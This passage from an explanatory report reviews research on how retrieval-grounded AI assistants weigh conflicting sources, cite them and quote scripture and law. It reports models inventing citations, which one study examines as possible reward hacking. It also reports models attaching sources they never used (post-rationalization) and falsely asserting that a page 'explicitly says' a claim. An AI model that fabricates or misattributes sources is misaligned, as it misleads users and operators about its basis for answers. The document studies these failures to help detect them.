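The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names strengthened this preference. When the researchers put the names of left-leaning and centrist outlets on right-leaning articles, the models chose those articles more often. An instruction not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources" had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

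Prompts did work when they named something to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to judge by price. An operator will probably get better results from "quote the edition this church reads" than from "be neutral". But the model still didn't choose the cheapest offer 30% of the time, so a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as the trusted-site list in Iceland also showed.

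If two articles look equally good, it is reasonable for a model to choose the one from the outlet with the better record. But people who disagree about a contested text often also disagree about which sources have good records. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the source preferences they found are desirable. Similar preferences might explain Ansari's reported lean towards the Shafi'i school, though nobody has tested this.

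Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. Preferences were generally stronger in the larger models, so operators shouldn't assume that today's much more capable models are free of them.

### Well supported but one-sided

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages. For the sets that had one right answer, GPT-5 found it 68.0% of the time when the passages described different dates, 61.5% when one contained misinformation, and 43.6% when the model had to spot faulty reasoning. No model did better than 44.3% on faulty reasoning.

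Other sets called for a balanced summary. The researchers estimated how much each passage contributed to the summary and scored the imbalance from 0 (equal contributions) to 100 (everything from one passage). When the passages gave different perspectives, GPT-5 scored 29.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.9. Earlier passages tended to contribute more. In the most extreme case, where the passages described different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for an estimated 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries. With about three passages per set, an equal share would have been about a third.

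A summary can be one-sided even when its claims are well supported, so checking its citations would not reveal the problem. When GPT-OSS-20B summarized different perspectives, the passages supported 92.5% of its claims, but the summaries had an imbalance score of 34.5.

Shuffling the passages would stop the same side from always coming first, but each user could still get a lopsided answer. An operator could instead have the model summarise each side separately and then combine the summaries, although their order might still affect the combined answer.

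### Background knowledge or better retrieval?

A model also needs some knowledge of the subject to judge between sources, and *IslamicLegalBench* tests models' knowledge of Islamic law. A specialist read 38 legal works from seven schools, including Twelver and Zaydi Shia works, and wrote 271 questions with answers. The team turned these into 718 test questions of 13 types, from naming a book's author to explaining the reason for a rule. Nine models answered from memory, and another model marked the answers. Two specialists independently marked a sample of 140 answers and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

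With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored highest (67.7%) and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest (31.0%). These scores give every question type equal weight, so a type with 5 questions counts as much as one with 267. If each question counts equally, GPT-5 scores about 77%. But the largest type, which asks whether a named book discusses a concept, inflates the models' scores, since even Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of those questions right.

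The models were much weaker on exact details. When asked whether an author mentioned another jurist's opinion, and whose, the best model was right only 47% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to list the conditions a medieval Hanafi manual sets for paying now for goods delivered later. It added two that were not in the reference answer, and the marker counted them as invented. Other Hanafi works include both conditions, so the model may have confused one book with another. Giving the model the right page should help prevent that mistake.

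The benchmark paper nevertheless argues that retrieval can't make up for missing background knowledge. Without that knowledge, the paper says, a model cannot reliably frame a search, judge whether a text is authentic, notice that two sources contradict each other, or tell an authoritative ruling from a minority or superseded one. The benchmark's 51 questions with false premises give the argument some support. One of them described a well-known Hanafi book as a major Maliki work. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86% of the false premises, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 8%. A model that accepts the wrong school in a question may well accept it on a mislabelled file too.

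The creators didn't test retrieval in the main study, and the evidence they cite from American legal research tools is mixed. Lexis+ AI, which retrieves legal sources, was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%, while GPT-4 alone was accurate on 49% and hallucinated on 43%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33%, less than GPT-4, but was accurate on only 42%. When the creators later ran their benchmark on Ansari, Ansari did no better than the best models without retrieval. But many of the questions are about what a particular book contains, and Ansari's corpora are mostly hadith collections and encyclopedias, so this result doesn't show how a model would do with the right books.

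Operators can supply much of the missing knowledge. A passage's record can give its school and say whether a later ruling replaced it. A list of synonyms can connect "temporary marriage" with *mut'a*, the term in the texts. The model then reads this information instead of having to remember it. The creators' argument is stronger for the open web, where nobody has prepared such records, and for judgements that are hard to write down in advance. For example, Ansari had an authentic text about making peace but wrongly used it to justify inventing messages between siblings.

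As a remedy, the creators propose training models on a broad collection of Islamic legal texts. This would probably help, but someone would have to choose those texts too, and users would find that choice even harder to inspect than the choice of a retrieval corpus.

### Four ways to handle a conflict

An operator can hide the sources' names from the model, set an order of precedence, report each position and who holds it, or ask the user. Operators can combine these methods, and each can mislead.

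**Hiding source names** prevents the model from favouring a source by reputation. It suits tasks such as comparing two accounts of the same event, where the model should judge by content. But the model may still be influenced by style, position or repetition. Hiding names is a mistake when the source is part of the evidence. The weight of a legal opinion depends on the court, and the weight of a hadith depends partly on who passed it on. As a possible compromise, the model could summarise each passage without seeing the source's name, and the software could restore the names before the model writes the answer.

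**An order of precedence** works well when the community already has one. For example, a higher court's ruling overrides a lower court's, and a revised catechism replaces the old one. When no such order exists, the operator decides the dispute by ranking the sources, even though the ranking looks like a technical setting.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that first sorts conflicts into three types. It ranks the sources for factual conflicts, prefers the latest source for conflicts over time, and presents all the views with attribution for conflicts of opinion. This is reasonable when the type is clear, but "Did Māori cede sovereignty?" could be any of the three. The system will put the Waitangi Tribunal's 2014 report ahead of its 1988 report if it treats their disagreement as one of time, but will present both if it treats the disagreement as one of opinion. The sorting step can therefore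 determine the answer before the model compares any evidence.

The system's ranking of factual sources has a similar weakness. It scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and gives the most weight to whichever criterion varies most among the retrieved sources. If two editions of the Qur'an, one in the Hafs reading and one in Warsh, differed only in their recency scores, the newer printing would rank higher. The paper also warns that rewarding consistency can favour a wrong majority.

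Reporting each position with its holders is usually the best default for a general audience, because it tells users there is a dispute and lets them check each side. But the attributions have to come from the corpus, because even the best model was right less than half the time when asked from memory which jurists an author mentioned. Broad labels can also mislead. "Shia scholars", for example, may hide a difference between Twelvers and Zaydis.

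Asking the user makes sense when the answer depends on a fact about them, such as which church they attend. It works badly when they don't know what the options mean. Someone who has only just heard of the Treaty of Waitangi can't usefully say whether they want an answer based on the Māori or the English text. Asking is also misleading when the answer doesn't depend on the user, as with whether John wrote the disputed words in 1 John 5:7.

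### When balance misleads

Giving every position equal space creates false balance, and search results can make this worse. Suppose a user asks who wrote *King Lear*. Nearly all scholars say Shakespeare, but a small group argues for Edward de Vere, Earl of Oxford. Doubters write about the question a great deal, while most scholars take the answer for granted, so a search might return five passages for each side. An answer that gave each side a paragraph would reflect the retrieved passages accurately but make scholars seem evenly divided.

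Some automatic tests would miss this error. Yang and colleagues measure how evenly an answer uses its passages, which suits their test because all the passages in each set are equally valid. On the question about *King Lear*, the same measure would reward false balance. *ConflictScore* (2026), which also measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents alike, so it can't tell a dispute between credible sources from one created by a conspiracy website. *ConflictScore* also tests having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, but this raised the score on one test only from 85.03 to 85.19. Such ratings could also bring back the source preferences that the operator was trying to control.

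The opposite error is omitting every view that few people hold. Zaydis are a small share of the world's Muslims, but a standard Zaydi ruling is mainstream for a Zaydi in Yemen, so its small following is no reason to call it fringe or leave it out of an answer for that user. Presenting the ruling as the general Muslim view would still be wrong. Kadous and colleagues describe promoting a minority opinion to the mainstream as a substantive error, even when the answer sounds right.

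On questions of fact, an assistant should give each view the weight its evidence deserves, however many people hold it. If asked who wrote *King Lear*, it could say that nearly all scholars credit Shakespeare and that a small group credits the Earl of Oxford, even though he died in 1604, before the play is usually thought to have been written. On questions about what a community teaches, the assistant should give the community's own main position first and identify any dissenting views as dissent.

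A claim that nearly all scholars hold a view needs its own source. A model that judges the balance of opinion by counting retrieved passages will get it wrong whenever one side has written more. The operator should therefore have a specialist state the balance in the passage's record, with a source and a date, because scholarly opinion can change.

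## Checking that citations are real, supportive and used

An answer can treat a dispute fairly and still cite its sources badly. An operator needs to know that each cited source exists, that it supports the statement it is cited for, that the model relied on it, and that the citation identifies the exact edition.

Suppose a corpus holds the King James Version and the American Standard Version of 1901, and a user asks how the Lord's Prayer ends in the Gospel of Matthew. The software groups translations by verse and sends the model only the American Standard text, in which the prayer ends with "deliver us from the evil one". The model answers that the prayer ends by praising God's kingdom, power and glory, and cites Matthew 6:13. Many Christians say those words in worship, so they almost certainly appear many times in the model's training data. The King James Version includes them, but the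 two oldest complete copies of Matthew don't, and most textual scholars think scribes added them.

| Check | Question | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | Passes, because Matthew has a verse 6:13 |
| Support | Does the source back the statement? | Passes, because the King James text of the verse has the words |
| Use | Did the model rely on the source? | Fails, because the model never received the King James text |
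| Edition | Does the citation identify the exact text? | Fails, because "Matthew 6:13" fits both translations and only one has the words |

A checker that accepts any translation of Matthew 6:13 would approve this answer, but a user who opened an American Standard Bible would not find the words there. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citation correctness, which means the source supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, which also requires that the source influenced what the model wrote.

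### Does the source exist?

Models that work from memory often invent references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered hypotheses in advance, then asked 12 models 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The models couldn't search, but the system that later judged their citations could.

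The answers contained 40,840 citations. A lookup in databases of papers and court cases classed 42.9% as fabricated, 35.4% as unverifiable and 21.7% as real. These figures are unreliable, because the lookup can't distinguish an invented work from a real one that the databases lack. It agreed with Naboulsi's labels on only 46% of a sample of 50. Adding a judge, a model with web search, raised the agreement to 96%, although calling every citation in that sample real would have matched 88% of the labels. On a later sample with more fabricated citations, the lookup and judge together were correct about 72% of the time. After the judge's corrections, about 34% of all answers contained a fabricated citation.

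Naboulsi tested whether post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches models to invent citations. In post-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the share to 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. Models without post-training seldom cited anything. When Naboulsi added three more models, three of the four without post-training fabricated less when asked for citations, and one fabricated more.

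Reward hacking could explain these results, if training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources. A simple scorer based only on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, almost entirely because they cited more. But models that only try to follow instructions would behave the same way, and Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. To settle the question, researchers would need to run an experiment that changes the reward during training.

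Operators should be wary of instructions such as "give at least two sources". When Naboulsi instead told models in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, also tested models without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it. The share of responses with fabricated references ranged from 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 98.4% (Ministral 3B, a very small model). Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Fifty of the 69 passages originally cited a fake reference, so some may have had no suitable paper to find,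 which could make the test harder than everyday use.

References to real papers often had wrong details. Where a title and identifier matched a real paper, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When it was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. An existence check therefore has to confirm that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same work.

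Assistants that can search still invent citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the systems it tested invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. Deep research agents, which run many searches before they answer, had the highest rates. Giving models a tool for testing links reduced the share of cited links that failed to open to below 1%, though the benefit depended on how well each model used the tool.

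An operator with a fixed corpus can prevent most false citations. The model cites each passage by the identifier that came with it, and the software rejects any identifier it didn't supply. The software then fills in the author, title and edition from the passage's record, so the model can't get them wrong. This won't catch sources that the model mentions only in its prose. An answer might cite a real verse correctly and then add that Augustine taught the same thing in a sermon. The software should also flag any author or work that appears in the answer but not in the retrieved passages.

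### Does it support the statement?

A real source can fail to support the statement it is cited for, and models are poor at noticing this when the source is on the right subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs and altered some to point to an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the right case. Fourteen model set-ups, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the text of the cited page or document and judged whether it supported the statement. The table shows the share of errors they caught.

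| Error | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

In one example, a court had quoted an earlier decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number so that the citation led to a description of competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" a statement must be considered in context.

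Roughly two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed came with a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it doesn't contain. Most of the wrong-page examples included a word-for-word quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have revealed this, so an operator should run one before asking a model to judge the citation.

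Verma also tried telling the models to look for the quoted words and to judge the page itself, not just its subject. With these instructions, the models caught 10–28 percentage points more of the wrong pages on opinions and 7–36 points more on briefs, but they also rejected 1–25 points more of the sound citations.

False alarms matter because most citations in a decent system are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. With its reasoning mode on and the original prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of sound citations. At those rates it would catch 30 of the 50 errors but also flag about 124 good citations, so four out of five warnings would be mistaken. A reviewer might accept that for a court filing, but few operators could accept it for every answer.

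True performance may be somewhat better than these scores. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time, so some of the altered pages may have supported the statement. Newer models may also do better, although the more capable models in this test didn't consistently score higher.

Scripture probably poses the same difficulty, since neighbouring verses often share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In Matthew 6:12, people ask God to forgive their debts, and in 6:14 Jesus promises that God will forgive those who forgive others. A checker that matches by subject could accept 6:12 as the source for the promise.

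An answer can also pass a support check while leaving its main claim uncited. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer cited several passages for the book's title but none for "three months", the only thing the user asked about.

### Did the model use it?

A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a retrieved passage that agrees with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model that can answer from memory may cite a passage naming Berlin as the capital, or one about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin". The first citation is correct, but nothing in the answer shows that the model didn't need the passage.

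A user verifying a single fact may not care whether the assistant used the source it cites, but the operator should, because choosing a corpus carefully achieves little if the assistant answers from memory. For example, an operator might replace the Catholic catechism's old paragraph on the death penalty with the revised one in the corpus, and the assistant might go on giving the old teaching while citing the new paragraph.

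Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model built for retrieval. They copied a few words from one of its answers into a passage that didn't support the answer, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had earlier judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time when the passage was random. The 57% comes from one 2024 model under conditions meant to provoke the behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of the usual rate.

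Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the answer didn't cite.
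3. The model answers again from the altered passages. The researchers find the matching sentence and note whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

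The control uses the same passages without the added words. The effect of planting them is the difference between the two rates:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

| Question set | Passages from | Cited when planted | Cited in control | Attr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% |
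| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate here is zero by design. Removing the added words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input, so it repeats an answer that didn't cite the passage. The control matters more in another version of the test, which adds the words to a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, but the control rate was 100%, so adding the words did not make the model more likely to cite the passage.

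Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. If that training also taught honest citation, the agents should have followed the planted words less often than the original model. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the other, an agent called R-Search followed them more often (5.9% against 2.9%). The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The lack of a clear improvement is unsurprising, since the reward didn't depend on whether citations were honest.

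The agents had learned to search in several steps, but in this test they had to work from five fixed passages and couldn't search, so they might cite differently when they choose their own sources. The researchers also used only one prompt and one small base model, much weaker than those in current assistants, and always put the added words at the end of a passage. The low rate on RAGTruth suggests the type of source matters a lot, so an operator can't assume any of these figures applies to a corpus of scripture or law.

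It is also unclear what the test measures. The altered passage does contain the words the researchers added, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how often it happens. Their results show that a few copied words can lead a model to cite the altered passage instead of a better source, but not whether the answer came from memory.

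Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model answers from memory. They took a figure, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that still gives the true figure is relying on memory instead of the passages. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. The same model followed the passages when they dated the first iPhone to 1967.

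Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. The rate generally rose with size within one model family. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so a user can't tell where an answer came from by whether it has a citation.

These rates depend partly on how believable the false date is. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was changed by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, but it is better for an assistant to report the conflict between its memory and its corpus. The largest model did this in about a quarter of cases, giving both the date in the passages and the one from its memory, and warning that the source looked wrong.

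Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers were no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That argument is sound for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it doesn't explain this result. The researchers had removed the true date from every passage, so the answers from memory contradicted their citations. The checkers apparently failed to detect a wrong date in a passage on the right subject, much as Verma's models failed to detect a wrong page.

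Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with relevant and irrelevant documents, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the point where it produced the answer mattered less than they had expected. They studied one model with one short document at a time and didn't trace how it arrived at the answer.

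Operators don't yet have a reliable way to check, for every answer, whether the model used the passages it cites. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, but even at its best, more than half of its warnings were wrong. Operators can instead test the whole system before launch by changing distinctive details in a private copy of the corpus and seeing whether the answers change too. These changes have to cover headings as well as text. Abbas and colleagues left the true dates in the passages' titles when they first ran their experiment, which roughly doubled some of the measured rates.

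If a statement has no support, the assistant should remove it, or search again and rewrite it based on the results. Finding a passage to fit the existing sentence would be deliberate post-rationalization, because the assistant would be citing a source it hadn't used to write the statement.

### Why famous texts may be more exposed

None of these experiments used scripture, so the claim that models bypass their sources more often when the text is famous is an inference. The best evidence comes from the experiment with false dates. One model stuck to the true date in 13.2% of cases when it could already give that date without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Models also recall widely repeated material better, and few texts appear online as often as the Lord's Prayer. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 100 references that a model had produced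 from memory, and those to the more frequently cited papers scored about 72% higher for accuracy.

Memory may also lead a model to answer when it should decline. *MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real facts with matching fictional ones. When a document lacked the evidence for an answer, models seemed slightly more likely to answer anyway if the facts were real, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

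A model that has memorized a text can still follow the retrieved copy. When the model could already give the date without retrieval, it followed the altered passages in 191 of 220 cases. An answer from memory does little harm if the corpus has the same wording the model memorized.

Quoting from memory does harm when the memorized text differs from the supplied source, as it often will when the text is contested. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a model that could reproduce much of the first *Harry Potter* book. In one line of the first chapter, the model's output has Hagrid returning a motorbike to Sirius, while the researchers' copy has him only putting it away. The researchers at first thought the model had invented this, but it was the wording of editions printed before 2004. A model that has memorized the Bible or the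 Qur'an may likewise have memorized an edition that the operator decided against.

### Which edition does the citation identify?

The Lord's Prayer answer passed its support check only because the checker accepted any translation. The software should compare each statement with the exact passage that the model received. Here that passage came from the American Standard Version, which lacks the prayer's closing words, so the answer would have failed the check. The assistant could then have corrected it and explained that the King James Version includes those words.

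The edition's name should come from the passage's record. If the model generates the name, it could put "American Standard Version" beside King James wording reproduced from its training data. The citation should also link to the passage in that edition, since verse numbering varies between editions.

Tools made for checking citations to modern research papers can be too lenient for contested texts. Naboulsi's judge treated a wrong year as a minor error if the work was real, which is reasonable for a medical paper. But editions of a contested text can differ in content from year to year, so a citation to "Erasmus's New Testament" with the wrong year could send a reader to an edition without the three heavenly witnesses.

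## Preventing invented and altered quotations

A citation can name the right verse and edition even when the quoted words differ from that edition's text. Most readers assume quotations are exact, so they seldom check them.

An invented quotation appears in no edition or translation of the named source, while an altered quotation comes from a real passage but has changed, missing or blended wording. Software can often correct an altered quotation from the stored text. An invented quotation has to be removed because there is no original to restore, and the statement that relies on it may have to be removed too.

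### How each kind arises

A language model quoting from memory generates a word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. When a passage appeared often in the training data, the most likely next word is usually the real one, but with a rare passage the model may produce wording that only sounds like the source. With famous passages, which the training data contains in several translations, the model can also start a verse in one translation and finish it in another.

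Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) summarises an early test, from December 2024, in which larger models recalled scripture well and smaller ones mixed translations or made up text. Ten of 11 models correctly quoted John 3:16, perhaps the best-known verse in the New Testament, from the New International Version (NIV). The eleventh, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote "one and only begotten Son", which combines the NIV's "one and only Son" with the King James Version's "only begotten Son".

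Only three of the 11 models could quote verse 16 of Obadiah, the shortest book in the Hebrew Bible. Llama 3.1 8B invented a sentence about the destruction of Tahpanhes, an Egyptian city that Obadiah never mentions. Llama 3.3 70B gave verse 15 instead. GPT-4o mini mostly followed the NIV but replaced its "drink and drink" with "drink and swallow", a phrase from the English Standard Version.

A passage's length mattered less than its familiarity. Ten of the 11 models reproduced all 23 verses of Romans 6 from the King James Version. The test had only six prompts, and developers have since replaced all these models, so its scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The kinds of error still matter because each needs a different repair.

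In its mistake on Obadiah, Llama 3.3 quoted scripture with the wrong verse number, so the quotation was neither invented nor altered. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records similar errors in writing about Islam. One answer quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" as Qur'an 2:62, but the words come from 2:256. Another gave "To you your religion, to me mine" as 29:46. The phrase is not in that verse, as the verification log correctly shows, but it is a recognisable rendering of 109:6. A checker that looks only at the cited verse would treat both quotations as inventions, so checkers need to search the whole book.

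### How often models misquote from memory

The misquotation rates that religious news sites repeat most come from Bobby Gruenewald, chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion. In March 2026, The Christian Post's *AI’s Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says* quoted him as saying that the best model misquotes scripture "at least 15% of the time", even in the most popular translations, and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time. The Christian Institute's *‘Even the best AI misquotes Scripture’ says Bible app boss* repeats the figures.

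Neither report says which models YouVersion tested, how many verses it used, or whether the models could search. The Christian Post adds that some errors may involve commas or minor wording changes, though Gruenewald considers every word and punctuation mark meaningful. If a misplaced comma counts as a misquotation, a 15% rate could include many verses that most readers would call correct. The figures also support YouVersion's earlier decision not to launch a chatbot. They are a good reason for operators to test for misquotation, but operators can't use them to predict how often a particular assistant will misquote.

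In November 2026, *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026) reported that YouVersion was working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations. These benchmarks may provide better figures. Gruenewald's larger worry is that small errors, repeated for years, could change the Bible text people know. Scribes introduced variants in much the same way, although a chatbot can repeat an error to far more people than a scribe could.

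In *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce Qur'anic verses and counted exact matches. Most small open models got fewer than 1% right, and the best commercial models reached 69%.

A score below 1% doesn't mean that the models invented 99% of the verses. Arabic can be written with marks for short vowels, and the Qur'an normally includes all of them, so a test that counts the marks gives a model dozens of chances to fail on each verse. For illustration, a model that gets each mark right 98% of the time would get every mark right in only about 45% of verses with 40 marks (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). A reader might recognise nearly all the rest. But a wrong mark can change the meaning, so a low score is a good reason not to let a model quote from memory.

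*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models, especially open-source ones, made up Qur'anic verses to justify their answers. In ordinary answers, though, vague sourcing may be more common than invention. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* describes as common both missing hadith numbers and phrases such as "The Prophet said" without a source, and as rare references that looked authentic but couldn't be traced. When an answer gives no reference, a checker has to find the saying by its wording alone.

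### How well models copy from a supplied text

A retrieval-grounded assistant should quote more accurately, because the passage is in the model's context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction*, using four American medical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections for each of 222 questions and told them to follow every medical claim with a short, word-for-word quotation.

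Software then searched for each quotation in the section it came from. It accepted exact copies, copies that differed only in details such as capitals, spacing or quotation-mark style, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. A language model judged whether the accepted quotations supported every part of the claim. This table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Quotations copied exactly | Quotations accepted | Claims fully supported by an accepted quotation |
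|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |

Stronger models copied almost perfectly, while the three weakest got between a fifth and a third of their quotations wrong even under the relaxed matching rules. Claude Haiku 4.5's misquotation rate was 31% under those rules but 55% when only exact copies counted as correct. A misquotation rate reported without its matching rule, such as YouVersion's, is therefore hard to interpret.

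A model is unlikely to have memorised a 2026 cholesterol guideline well enough for its memory to interfere with copying the text, so these rates may be too optimistic for famous texts such as the Lord's Prayer. Even at GPT-5.4's rate, an assistant that printed 10,000 quotations would get about 260 wrong.

Even an exact quotation can leave part of a claim unsupported, as the last column of the table shows. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. It quoted a recommendation to discuss the aspirin, but the quotation didn't mention 12 weeks. Another model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had received and found enough additional evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the claims therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little. Explicitly prompting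 for quotations that covered every point of a claim helped most of the models, but a gap remained.

Two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper, mostly agreed with the judging model on a sample of 70 cases (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), so the differences between models are probably real. The questions were synthetic, though, and the guidelines always contained an answer. Models may quote worse when the guidelines contain nothing suitable.

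Exact words can also mislead by omission. "There is no God" is an accurate quotation from Psalm 14, where the words before it are "The fool hath said in his heart". Ellipses can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues required at least two fragments of ten or more characters, in their original order, but "Thou shalt … commit adultery" meets that requirement. For scripture and law, it is safer to ban ellipses within a verse or clause and to show the whole verse or clause around any partial quotation.

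### Checking a quotation step by step

An operator can check quotations after the model has written its answer and before the user sees it:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that presents itself as a quotation.
2. Normalize the quotation and the stored texts, which means removing differences in spelling, spacing and marks that don't matter.
3. Look for an exact match, first in the cited passage and then everywhere else.
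4. If there is none, look for the closest passage.
5. Correct the quotation, label it as unverified, or remove it.

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams had to find Qur'anic verses and hadiths in answers written by language models, decide whether each was accurate, and correct the wrong ones. Thirteen teams took part in the final phase.

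Quotations are hard to find because models often quote without quotation marks. In *TCE at IslamicEval 2025*, ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for phrases that usually introduce scripture. Their system scored 86.11% on F1, which falls when a system misses quotations or marks ordinary text as a quotation. In earlier trials, splitting long answers into chunks raised detection accuracy from 79.5% to 86.0%.

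Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, reached 90.06% with a reasoning model that could run code. It needed the code because the task required the exact start and end positions of each quotation, and language models count characters badly. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task scored 87.10% and would suit an operator who has to check every answer cheaply.

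Operators can make this step easier by telling the model to put every quotation inside a special marker, as in the medical study. They still need to search for unmarked quotations, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quoted evidence straight into its prose despite its instructions.

### Normalizing without erasing a variant

In English, normalizing mostly means ignoring capitals, line breaks and the difference between straight and curly quotation marks. Normalizing Arabic is much harder. Printed copies of the Qur'an use a traditional spelling called Uthmani, while most Arabic software is designed for modern standard spelling. A computer can therefore fail to match the two spellings of a verse, even when a reader would pronounce them identically.

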